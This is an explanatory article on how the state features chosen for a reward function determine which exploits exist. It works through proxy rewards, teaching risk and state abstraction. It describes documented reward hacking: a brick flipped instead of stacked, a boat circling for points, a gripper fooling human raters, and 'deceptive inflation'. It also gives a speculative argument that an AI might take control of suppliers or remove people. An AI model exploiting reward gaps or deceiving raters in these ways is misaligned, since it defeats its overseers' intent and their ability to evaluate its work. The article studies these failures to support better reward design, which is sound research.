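# How the choice of state features in a reward function shapes which exploits exist

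## What does it mean for a reward to be defined over features?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to act by trying things and receiving a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. The rule that produces this number is the reward function. Designers usually compute the reward from a few quantities they can measure, called state features, rather than from everything in the agent's surroundings. Examples are the distance to a destination or the amount of dirt on a floor. An agent that becomes very good at raising its reward may find exploits, behaviours that score well on the chosen features but are bad in other ways, and the choice of features strongly affects which exploits exist. The same is true for language models when developers grade their answers against a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that act as features.

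### A cleaning robot as a decision process

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates several kinds of AI accident with one fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office. This section uses a household version of that robot to introduce the basic vocabulary.

The state is a complete description of the home at one moment, including where the robot is, how full its battery is, where the dirt is, and whether the vase in the hall is upright. An action is anything the robot can do next, such as driving forward or switching on the vacuum. Each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance, since a wheel may slip. A policy is the robot's rule for assigning each state an action or a probability for each available action. Running a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions.

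The agent receives a reward at every step, and its task is to maximise the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less. The reward at step t is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away is multiplied by 0.729. The states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, a distribution of starting states, the discount factor and the reward function together form a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state, so the past matters only through what the present state records of it.

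### From features to returns

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added features to this picture in a simple form. A feature map φ takes the full state s and returns a list of k numbers, each between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Their example was driving, with features such as whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The weights w set how much each feature matters relative to the others.

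Suppose the cleaning robot's designer gives a weight of 0.8 to the fraction of the floor that is clean, and a weight of −0.2 to a second feature that is 1 when the motor runs at its loud setting and 0 otherwise. Over three steps, the floor is 50%, 70% and then 100% clean, and the motor is loud only at the second step. The rewards are 0.40, 0.36 and 0.80, so with γ = 0.9 the discounted return is 0.40 + 0.324 + 0.648 = 1.372.

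One can also total each feature first and apply the weights afterwards. The discounted total for cleanliness is 0.5 + 0.63 + 0.81 = 1.94, and for noise it is 0.9. Then 0.8 × 1.94 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.372 again. The agreement is no accident. The weights do not change from step to step, so they can come outside the sum, and outside the average over chance events as well:

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ)] = E[Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ)] = w · E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w · μ(π)

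Here E is the average over the trajectories that the policy π produces. The list μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, which are the average discounted totals of each feature. These k numbers determine the policy's expected return. However many states the home has and however complex the policy is, this robot's expected return depends on only two numbers, neither of which describes the vase.

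A weighted sum is less restrictive than it seems, because the designer can build any curve or threshold into a feature, such as one that equals 1 only when the whole floor is clean. What the reward can express therefore depends heavily on the choice of features. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that crosses different kinds of ground. A weighted sum can express what the designer wants if each type of terrain has its own indicator, but if the terrain is coded as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighting of the three would come close.

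### The agent can act on more than its reward reads

Only the reward is computed from the features φ. The policy uses the state itself, or whatever the agent's sensors detect of it. A cleaning robot with a camera can see a vase, predict that it will topple and plan its route accordingly, even if its reward has no term for vases.

A reward function can discard information that is in the robot's observations, as a simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. Their robot observed 50 numbers for each patch of ground, and lava produced a different pattern of numbers from grass, dirt or the target. In one version of the experiment, the designer's reward came from a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and target, so the robot received the same reward for a lava patch as for the safe ground that the patch resembled.

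Better sensors therefore don't fix a reward that omits a relevant feature. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained an agent to set social-distancing rules in a simulated epidemic. Its reward counted infections and the severity of the rules but left out political cost, which the researchers included when they judged the results. When they increased the rate of testing, which gave the agent better information, its reward stayed about the same, but its performance with political cost included fell slightly.

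### True reward, proxy reward and exploits

The epidemic experiment had two reward functions, and the distinction between them applies throughout this subject. The true reward is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy reward is what the agent receives, computed from the chosen features. In the notation of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, w* stands for the true weights and w̃ for the weights the designer chose.

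In an experiment, the researcher writes both the true reward and the proxy. Outside experiments, the true reward is usually unavailable. Abbeel and Ng remark that a driver's true reward may be something like personal happiness, which is very hard to state as a function of the traffic, though easy to name. One may also doubt that any single number captures what people want. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, replies that the framework requires less than it appears to, because multiplying the true utility function by a positive number, or adding a constant, gives one that serves equally well. The framework does make the substantive assumption that there is some correct way of trading one good against another.

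An exploit is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward. In the three-step run, if a vase stands on the direct route across the room, the agent can drive through it and have the floor 90% clean at the second step instead of 70%. The discounted return rises by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144, from 1.372 to 1.516. If the vase cracks without scattering, neither feature reflects the damage, so the agent keeps the whole gain. In reward hacking, the process that leads to such behaviour, the agent gains proxy reward while true reward falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it similarly for language models, as training that shifts a model towards outputs that maximise the proxy and degrade the true objective.

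### Three gaps in the features, and one fault in the weights

Features can fall short of the true reward in several ways, and the robot of Amodei and colleagues supplies an example of each.

An omitted feature is one that the true reward depends on but the proxy reward does not. For example, if a robot's proxy reward depends only on how clean the floors are, it omits whether a vase is intact.

A coarse feature gives the same value to states that differ in true reward. If a robot earns a point for each stray object it throws out, it gets the same reward for throwing out somebody's phone as for a candy wrapper.

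Designers include a stand-in feature in a reward because it usually correlates with what they want. For example, bleach use normally rises with the amount of cleaning done, but a robot rewarded for using bleach can earn that reward by pouring it down the drain.

These categories overlap. For example, a reward for seeing no mess is coarse, since a clean room and a covered camera produce the same reading. It is also a stand-in for a clean room, since in ordinary operation the robot sees no mess only when the room is clean.

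A fourth fault is giving features the wrong weights. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, worth 1, 1.5 and 3 to the owner. A proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, by 2 to 1, but the owner prefers the kitchen, by 3 to 2.5. In this setting, a proxy is open to hacking exactly when the two rewards rank some pair of room sets in opposite order. If the rooms were worth 1, 2 and 3, equal rewards would not reverse any ranking. The features are sound in both cases, so the designer can fix the reward by changing only the weights.

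Changing the weights cannot fix a gap in the features. Abbeel and Ng allow for such a gap by writing the true reward as w* · φ(s) plus a remainder, called e(s) here, that the features cannot express. If e(s) is zero everywhere, any error in the reward comes from the weights. If a feature is omitted or too coarse, e(s) varies between states with identical feature values. With a stand-in feature, e(s) can be close to zero in every state the designer has checked but large in the unusual states an agent seeks out, so ordinary testing easily misses the gap.

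Other authors classify proxy errors differently. Pan and colleagues separate misweighting from "ontological" errors, where the proxy uses a different quantity for the same concept (average speed instead of commuting time), and from scope errors, where it measures the right thing in only some places (speed on highways but not on local streets). In the terms used here, average speed is a stand-in feature, and the scope error omits the local streets. Pan and colleagues also classify the missing political cost in their epidemic example as ontological, but here it counts as an omitted feature. Neth distinguishes proxies that use a subset of the true features, proxies that use all of them but combine them too simply, and proxies that use something merely correlated.

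Some evidence suggests that the distinction between features and weights matters in practice. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks. They report that true reward dropped under four of the five proxies with ontological or scope errors, and under one of the four with wrong weights. Nine hand-made cases cannot establish how often each kind of error lowers true reward. Wrong weights can also cause harm, as when an agent playing the Atari game Riverraid lost true reward with longer training under a proxy whose only error was giving smooth movement too little weight.

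### Why designers use few features

Designers have reasons to leave features out of a reward even when the omission can cause trouble, the first being that some features take too much work to measure. Amodei and colleagues imagine judging the cleaning robot by how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so the designer uses an easier check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Pan and colleagues give the example of recommendation systems, whose engineers might want to maximise users' well-being but count clicks or hours watched instead.

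More features also take more data to learn from. Abbeel and Ng studied agents that learn from an expert's demonstrations without being given the weights, and proved that the following number of demonstrations m is enough:

m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

Here ε is the acceptable shortfall from the expert's performance, and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding that shortfall. The sufficient number grows slightly faster than k, the number of features. At δ = 0.05, going from 10 features to 20 multiplies it by about 2.2. A learner may manage with fewer than the formula gives, but the growth with k is a reason for a designer with little data to keep the feature list short.

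A reward with few features is also easier to read and to tune. Abbeel and Ng say their field is founded on the assumption that the reward function is the most succinct definition of a task, and a definition with thousands of terms loses that advantage. Each feature also needs a weight, and people set weights badly. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. They report that engineers often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. That is feasible with five weights but hardly feasible with five hundred.

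For language models, Wang and colleagues describe an evaluator that compresses the many features of the true objective, including truthfulness, tone and safety, into one score. They attribute this compression to the evaluator's limited capacity, checks that return only pass or fail, and limits on how much text the evaluator can process at once. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may then receive the same score.

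### Russell's observation

Optimising a reward can affect the features it leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The remark is part of a wider argument, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, that the danger comes from a machine's skill at making decisions combined with a utility function that does not quite match human values.

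The cleaning robot shows why one might expect this. Steering around the vase takes time that the robot could spend cleaning. Because the proxy reward doesn't depend on the vase, even a tiny gain in cleanliness is enough reason for the robot to knock it over, as Amodei and colleagues observe of side effects in general. The same reasoning applies to every later vase in its path.

But "often" is an important qualification in Russell's sentence, and the claim needs testing. A vase in a room the robot never enters is safe under any reward. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a forum post about the sentence, objects that its truth is not immediately obvious and that much depends on what the system must achieve. A factory AI told to make as many widgets as possible gains from controlling ever more of the world, while one told to keep output at an ordinary level seems to have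 little reason to disturb anything. The post then argues that even this second AI could be dangerous, because output fluctuates by chance and a reward that penalises every deviation also favours unusually small fluctuations. The AI could secure those by taking control of its suppliers or removing people who might interfere. This argument about incentives has not been tested by experiment, and it assumes an agent capable of such actions.

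Maximising a proxy reward can push the features it omits to extremes without causing harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain assumptions, maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. In response, Neth describes a case in which two goods share a budget and the proxy counts only the good that is worth twice as much per unit. Maximising the proxy reduces the other good to its minimum, but the result is still the best available outcome by the true measure.

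## Which behaviours can the reward not tell apart?

Changing the weights cannot fix a gap in the features, because some pairs of policies earn equal reward whatever the weights are. Linear algebra provides a way to identify these pairs and to bound how much their true rewards can differ.

### Differences that no weights can register

Let φ(s) now list every feature that the true reward depends on, so that the true reward is w* · φ(s). The designer can compute a reward only from Aφ(s), where A is a matrix that turns the full list of features into another, usually shorter, list. Each row of A defines one feature available to the designer as a weighted sum of the features in φ(s). A row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere copies one feature, and a row with several non-zero entries combines features. For example, if φ counts the candy wrappers and the phones that a cleaning robot throws out,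 the row (1, 1) gives only the total number of objects thrown out.

If the designer puts weights w on the available features, a policy π has an expected return of w · Aμ(π), where μ(π) is its list of feature expectations. The returns of two policies π₀ and π₁ therefore differ by

w · Aμ(π₁) − w · Aμ(π₀) = w · A(μ(π₁) − μ(π₀))

The null space of A is the set of vectors that A maps to zero. If μ(π₁) − μ(π₀) is in this set, the right-hand side is zero for every w, so the two policies always earn equal reward and tuning the weights cannot make an agent prefer one to the other.

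For the row (1, 1), the null space contains the multiples of (1, −1), which represent discarding more wrappers and the same number fewer phones. A robot that discards ten wrappers earns as much as one that discards six wrappers and four phones. For the household robot whose reward depends on cleanliness and noise, any difference that affects only the vase is in the null space.

If two policies produce the same features at every step, no function of those features can tell them apart, however complicated it is. Other pairs of policies match only on average. Suppose one robot keeps the floor half clean all day, while another tosses a coin each morning and keeps the floor either spotless or filthy. Their expected total cleanliness is equal, so no weight on cleanliness can tell them apart. A designer could do so with the same dirt sensor by adding a feature that equals 1 only when the whole floor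 is clean.

### Teaching risk

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) introduced a measure of how much harm these ties can do. In its setting, a teacher knows the true features, and a learner imitates the teacher using different ones. For example, the teacher may be a human driver who thinks in high-level concepts, and the learner a car with only distance sensors and cameras. The learner matches the teacher's feature expectations as far as its own features allow. The same mathematics applies to a designer choosing what a reward will depend on.

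They scale the true weights so that w* has length 1, and define the teaching risk as

ρ(A; w*) = the largest value of w* · v over all vectors v of length 1 in the null space of A

Each v is a direction in which behaviour could change without affecting the reward, and w* · v is the rate at which true reward changes in that direction. The teaching risk also equals the length of the part of w* in the null space, so it ranges from 0 to 1. A risk of 1 means that the true reward depends only on directions the available features do not measure. If the risk is 0, the true reward is a weighted sum of the available features, so a correct choice of weights exists and Abbeel and Ng's remainder e(s) is zero.

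A bound on the damage follows directly. Let d = μ(π₁) − μ(π₀) be the difference between two policies that tie under every available reward, and let ‖d‖ be its length. Dividing d by ‖d‖ gives a vector of length 1 in the null space, so w* · d/‖d‖ is at most ρ. The same holds for −d. Multiplying through by ‖d‖ gives

|w* · d| ≤ ρ(A; w*) · ‖d‖

The left-hand side is the gap between the two policies in true return.

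In practice two policies rarely match exactly. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues covers policies that are only close in the available features. If ‖Ad‖ is less than some small number ε, then

|w* · d| < ε/σ(A) + ρ(A; w*) · diam μ(Π)

The proof splits d into two orthogonal parts, one of which lies in the null space. That part is no longer than d, and d is no longer than diam μ(Π), the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. The null-space part can therefore change the true return by at most ρ · diam μ(Π).

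The other part is at right angles to the null space, and σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of any such vector. Since A maps this part to a vector shorter than ε, the part is shorter than ε/σ(A). Because w* has length 1, the part cannot change the true return by more than ε/σ(A). Better training can shrink ε, but shrinking ρ requires a change of features.

### A corridor of five cells

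Haug and colleagues illustrate the idea with five cells in a row. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. Each cell has its own feature, which is 1 when the agent is there and 0 otherwise. The true weights are proportional to (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1), or about (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.63) when scaled to length 1. Under the best policy, the agent moves right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5.

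If the reward depends only on whether the agent is in the middle cell, the null space contains every vector whose third entry is zero. The true weights w* form such a vector, so the teaching risk is 1. If the designer adds a feature for cell 5, the part of w* in the null space becomes (−0.63, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0), and the risk falls to the length of that vector, 0.77. Adding a feature for cell 1 as well leaves only the entries for cells 2 and 4, and the risk falls to 0.45.

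Now compare two policies. One, called π_R here, heads for the middle cell and then alternates between cells 3 and 4. Its mirror image, π_L, alternates between cells 3 and 2. Both reach the middle as fast as possible and return to it every second step, so both are optimal if the middle cell carries a positive reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, their feature expectations are

μ(π_R) = (0.20, 0.38, 4.65, 4.57, 0.20)
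μ(π_L) = (0.20, 4.57, 4.65, 0.38, 0.20)

π_R has a true return of 1.32, and π_L has a true return of −1.32. Features for cells 1 and 5 do not help separate the two policies, because each policy occupies an end cell only when it starts there. The two lists are 5.92 apart, which gives the following bounds.

| Cells the reward depends on | Teaching risk | Bound on the gap in true return | Actual gap |
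|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 5.92 | 2.65 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.775 | 4.59 | 2.65 |
| 1, 3 and 5 | 0.447 | 2.65 | 2.65 |

In the last row the bound is exact, because the two policies differ in precisely the worst direction that remains.

A feature for cell 4 would have separated the pair. But adding it to the middle-cell feature alone lowers the teaching risk only from 1 to 0.95, because cell 4 has half the weight of cell 5. Teaching risk measures the worst direction overall, so a large reduction can still leave a particular harmful pair tied.

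### How loose the bound is

Haug and colleagues tested teaching risk on a 20-by-20 grid divided into 100 small squares, each with its own feature and a random true weight. They drew random matrices A with anywhere from 1 to 100 rows, five of each size, and trained a learner with each one. The learners' true performance varied less as teaching risk fell, as the theorem suggests. But many learners did well even at fairly high risk, especially when the discount factor was high, so the bound is often far too pessimistic. With a high discount factor, an agent loses little by arriving late, so it needs to know of only one good region, even a distant one.

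Some of the slack exists because teaching risk includes changes that no policy can make. In the corridor, the discounted time spent in all five cells always adds up to 10, so any time gained in one cell must come from the others. Including only changes that keep this total fixed lowers the risk for a reward on cells 3 and 5 from 0.77 to 0.68. Teaching risk also depends on how one writes the reward. Adding 1 to each of the original corridor weights doesn't change how any policies rank, but it lowers the risk for the middle cell alone from 1 to 0.93.

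*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) compares two rewards in a way that avoids both problems. The method discards the part of each reward that contributes equally to every policy's return, then measures the angle between the remaining parts. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Teaching risk worked better for choosing which feature to add next. Haug and colleagues repeatedly gave the learner whichever feature lowered the risk most. This beat adding features at random in all their experiments, and it performed nearly as well as a much slower method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate. On a smaller grid with a few very good cells and a few obstacles, the procedure usually chose one of those cells first. However, calculating the risk requires w*, which designers rarely have outside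 experiments.

### When the best policy never comes out on top

A truly optimal policy may do worse than tie. Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues states that if the teaching risk is above zero, the truly optimal policy is suboptimal under every reward that the available features allow. (One has to exclude the reward whose weights are all zero, since every policy is optimal under that.)

The proof assumes that the achievable feature expectations form a solid shape with a smooth boundary, such as a ball. A linear reward reaches its maximum at the point farthest in the direction of its weights, and on a ball this point is different for each direction. The truly optimal policy is at the point for w*. The weights of every reward built from the available features are at right angles to the null space, but w* has a component in the null space whenever the risk is above zero. No available reward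 therefore has the same direction as w*, so the truly optimal policy maximises none of them.

In a decision process with finitely many states and actions, the shape has flat sides rather than smooth ones. Karwowski and colleagues show that the discounted frequencies with which policies take each action in each state form a polytope, which generalises a polygon to any number of dimensions. Its corners come from deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Feature expectations are weighted sums of these frequencies, so they form a polytope too.

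A corner can be the furthest point in many directions at once, so different rewards can share an optimal policy. The corridor is a counterexample to the proposition's conclusion. If the true reward depends on cells 3 and 5, the teaching risk is 0.77, yet the policy that is optimal under the true reward is also optimal under a reward for cell 5 alone.

The conclusion does hold in the corridor when the middle cell is the only available feature. Discounted time in that cell ranges from 0.20 to 4.65 across all policies. A positive weight favours policies that keep returning to the middle, while a negative weight favours policies that stay out of it, which keeps an agent that starts on the left among the bad cells. The truly optimal policy spends 0.54 in the middle, which is between the two extremes, so neither a positive nor a negative weight makes it the best policy.

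Flat sides also produce ties. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of a goods terminal that scores its plans on two criteria. The achievable totals include the corners (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2), and a compromise at (1, 2), halfway along one side. Each corner is the only best outcome under some choice of weights, but the compromise can at most tie with the corners on either side of it, when the first criterion has a weight of zero and the second a positive weight. A designer who wanted exactly that compromise would need another feature.

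The same geometry limits what we can learn about a reward by watching good behaviour, because if many weightings lead to the same corner, seeing an agent choose it does not reveal which weighting is correct. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) examines small grids with two kinds of cell and finds that some layouts narrow the possible weights to a thin wedge while others leave a wide range. How much a layout narrows them depends on the directions in which it lets feature totals differ, and more feedback from the same layout does not make up for missing directions.

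Haug and colleagues also prove a milder version of their proposition. For any teaching risk below 1, some available reward with weights of length 1 places the truly optimal policy within

diam μ(Π) · ‖A‖ · ρ/√(1 − ρ²)

of the top, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The last factor is 0.5 at a risk of 0.45 and about 1.2 at 0.77, and it grows without limit as the risk approaches 1. The proof does not need a smooth boundary, so this result is the safer one to rely on for finite processes.

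### Rooms that are only "clean" or "not clean"

Many rewards sort states into a few categories and give every state in a category the same score. This is a special case of the matrix A. If each state has its own feature, A adds up the time spent in each category, and its null space consists of shifts of time between states in the same category.

Suppose a room can be in four states. The true reward is 1 when the room is clean, 0 when there is a mess under the rug, 0 when there are crumbs on the floor, and −1 when it is filthy. The robot's sensor reports the first two states as "clean" and the other two as "not clean". The average true reward is 0.5 in the "clean" category and −0.5 in the "not clean" category. The part of w* in the null space is the difference between each state's true reward and its category's average, which has a size of 0.5 for every state. After scaling, the teaching risk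 is 0.71.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also merge states to reduce the computation needed for planning, and they have studied when this is harmless. Li, Walsh and Littman drew this work together in 2006 in a theory of state abstraction. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by the same three researchers, summarises the theory's five types of abstraction. The strictest type merges two states only if they give the same rewards and lead to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. The second requires every action to have the same value in both states under every policy, and the third requires this only under optimal behaviour. The fourth requires only that the states share a best action and its value, and the loosest requires only that they share a best action.

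Planning over the merged states produces a policy that is optimal in the original problem for every type of merging except the loosest, which preserves only the best action. Two states can share a best action but differ in value, and that difference matters when choosing actions that lead to them. In a small test world, Walsh and colleagues describe each state by a colour, a counter and two coordinates. The loosest type keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and planning with it gives a suboptimal policy. The type that also preserves the value of the best action keeps both coordinates, and its policy is optimal.

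The category "clean" fails even the loosest test because it includes rooms that call for different actions. The robot has nothing left to do in a room that really is clean, but it should lift the rug in a room with dirt hidden under it.

Merging states that are nearly alike causes a limited loss. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, merge states whose optimal action values differ by at most ε. With rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the resulting policy loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is zero when the values match exactly. At γ = 0.9 this is 200ε. Since no policy can then earn more than 10, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.05. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) proves a bound on the loss per episode from treating each category as a single state, and shows that the bound cannot be improved by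 more than a constant factor.

In these results, the agent chooses its actions from the category alone. An agent that sees the full state but receives a coarse reward can also choose which state within a category to bring about. If every category's score is within δ of the true reward of each state in it, the proxy return of any policy, which is the discounted sum of these scores, differs from its true return by at most δ/(1 − γ). The policy with the highest proxy return therefore falls short of the best possible true return by at most 2δ/(1 − γ). For the room, with scores of 0.5 and −0.5, δ is 0.5 and the possible loss at γ = 0.9 is 10. A robot that leaves the mess under the rug forever loses exactly this much, because its true return is 0, against 10 for a robot that keeps the room clean, and both have a proxy return of 5.

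Designers can sometimes use categories safely if they choose them with the true reward in mind. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a procedure that builds a reward from an agent's action and the category of its state. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward loses at most

2ε_R/(1 − γ)² + γ · ε_T · R_max/(2(1 − γ)³)

Here ε_R and ε_T measure how much rewards and transition probabilities differ within a category, and R_max is the largest reward. At γ = 0.9, the bound multiplies ε_R by 200 and ε_T · R_max by 450, so it is weak unless the states in each category are very similar.

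The score for a category also depends on which of its states the designer expects to see. Abel and colleagues define a category's reward as a weighted average of its states' rewards and allow any weights that add up to 1. If one in a hundred apparently clean rooms has a mess under the rug, a reasonable score for "clean" is 0.99. That score suits ordinary rooms, but a robot that learns to hide messes under the rug collects 0.99 at every step for a state worth 0.

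### Indifference and pressure

If hiding the mess takes exactly as long as removing it, both earn the same reward. The robot may do either, depending on its starting policy or on how its learning algorithm breaks ties. This kind of tie is called indifference, a word Amodei and colleagues also use for an objective that ignores part of the environment.

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that such ties make behaviour fragile. A change in the reward alters the optimal value of any action by at most the size of the change divided by 1 − γ, so values change smoothly. But if two actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small change in reward can switch an agent from one to the other. Xu applies this to language models that receive a reward only for a correct final answer. A sound derivation receives no more reward than a shortcut followed by an invented justification, so the reward does not favour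 proper reasoning. A small additional reward can also break the tie in favour of the behaviour the designer wants. Xu proves that a bonus for randomness in the policy removes the sudden jumps, with some loss of performance.

If hiding the mess under the rug is one step quicker than removing it, the robot collects the score for "clean" one step sooner, so the reward favours hiding it. The features register the time saved, but the harm is still in the null space and doesn't affect the reward. The two policies no longer tie, so an agent that optimises well will reliably hide the mess.

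The two situations also need corrections of different sizes. Suppose the designer of the household robot adds a feature that is 1 while the vase is intact, with a weight of 0.05. If two equally fast routes cross the room and only one hits the vase, any positive weight is enough to make the robot take the other. In the three-step run, however, driving through the vase gained 0.144 in discounted return. With the new feature, the robot would lose 0.05 in each of the last two steps because the vase is broken. This reduces the discounted return by 0.05 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 0.086, so the robot would still drive through the vase. The weight would have to exceed 0.084 to make it go around.

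## Which exploit follows from which gap in the features?

The vase and rug examples are invented, but researchers have recorded agents exploiting gaps of each kind. In most of these cases, the faulty feature explains what the agent did and suggests a feature that would have prevented it. It does not explain why some agents find an exploit while others with the same reward never do.

### A brick turned upside down

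In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. Random movements hardly ever stack two bricks, so an arm rewarded only for stacking learned nothing. They therefore added smaller rewards for reaching and grasping the brick. At one stage of the design, the arm flipped the brick over because the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick.

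Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues describe the mistake in more detail in *Specification gaming* (2020). The reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face while the arm was not touching it. If the two bricks are the same size, a stacked brick has its bottom face one brick's height above the table. The bottom face of a brick lying upside down on the table is slightly higher, because the brick rests on its studs. The height of that face is therefore almost the same for a finished stack as for a brick that the arm has merely tipped over, which is much easier. The arm's observations included the orientation of both bricks, so the policy had information that the reward did not use.

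Krakovna and colleagues name two conditions that a fuller specification would include. The top face of the brick must be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip. The bottom face must also line up with the top of the other brick, which rules out an upright brick propped up somewhere else.

How the designer combines these conditions also matters. If being upright earns a separate bonus, a flipped brick still earns the full reward for height, and an arm that has not yet managed to stack may learn to flip the brick instead. A single feature that equals 1 only when every condition holds gives no reward for the flip, but it also gives no partial credit to an arm that is still learning, which the smaller rewards were added to provide. In Popov and colleagues' published reward function, the grasping feature requires the brick to be at least 3 cm above the table, which they say is possible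 only if the arm is holding it.

### A boat race scored by points

A stand-in feature can work well as long as the players are people. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent they trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. Clark and Amodei assumed that the score would reflect that aim.

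The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

A player who drives around the course earns points while making progress, but an agent circling in the lagoon can earn points without progressing because the targets return. Rewarding each target only once would remove the gain from circling, although the agent would still have no reason to hurry or to finish. Progress along the course would be a better feature, provided that moving backwards loses as much reward as moving forwards gains. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for steering a bicycle closer to a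 goal. The agent learned to circle the goal, collecting reward on each approach without arriving.

Clark and Amodei suggested learning from human demonstrations or ratings instead, and thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. But ratings depend on what the raters can see.

### Features of the world and features of a sensor reading

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a system, developed with DeepMind, that learns its reward from such ratings. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. The system fits a reward function to these choices, and the agent trains on that reward. About 900 choices were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. But a robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it.

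This worked because a camera image shows the direction of a point but not its distance. A point with sideways offset x, height y and distance z from the lens appears in the image at a position proportional to (x/z, y/z), and doubling all three numbers leaves that position unchanged. A gripper in front of an object can therefore look almost the same as a gripper around it. The null space in the previous section consists of changes that do not affect the output of a linear feature map. Movement along the camera's line of sight plays the same role here, although the map from scene to image is not linear.

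The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth. In a simulation, a designer could also compute the distance from the gripper's fingers to the object directly. That distance is a feature of the world rather than of the sensor reading the raters judged.

An agent can raise the value of a sensor feature either by changing the world in the intended way or by changing how the reading is produced, as when a cleaning robot covers its own camera. Outside a simulation, every reward must come from some reading or human judgement, so a better sensor narrows the gap between the reading and the intended outcome but doesn't remove it. For example, a touch sensor in the gripper would expose the trick with the camera, but the robot could trigger that sensor by pressing against the table.

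John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, called the general difficulty the pointers problem. People care about things in their own understanding of the world, such as whether a friend is happy, and no instrument measures these directly. *The Pointers Problem Distilled*, another writer's summary, explains that an AI that relies only on people's judgements of which outcome is better will optimise their estimates of what they value, so it would treat suffering that nobody can see as acceptable. A follow-up post, *The Pointers Problem*, argues that even a perfect model of how people judge options would not be enough, because a search for options that people rate highly finds ones that look good, whether or not they are good.

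*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a post about a theoretical paper on learning from human feedback, calls one resulting failure "deceptive inflation", in which performance looks better than it is. The paper proposes improving on this by modeling what the human believes. For the gripper, this would mean treating a rater's approval as evidence that the rater thought the robot was holding the object, which is weaker than evidence that the robot was holding it.

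These conceptual arguments do not establish how often such failures occur. The gripper case shows that a gap of this type can be easy to close once somebody notices it. The pointers problem is more serious when nobody knows which cue is missing.

### Paying for a step on the way

Popov and colleagues found another failure while designing their rewards. The arm held the brick but did not stack it, because stacking it meant losing the grasping reward before getting the stacking reward. Grasping is useful only as a means to stacking, but the arm was rewarded for it as if it were valuable in itself.

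Marklund and colleagues analyse this mistake in a decision process with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it chooses to move, it reaches an intermediate state with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. In the intermediate state, the reward is −1 and the agent may stay or move on. Moving on takes it to the goal, where the reward is a large number M, and from there it returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step.

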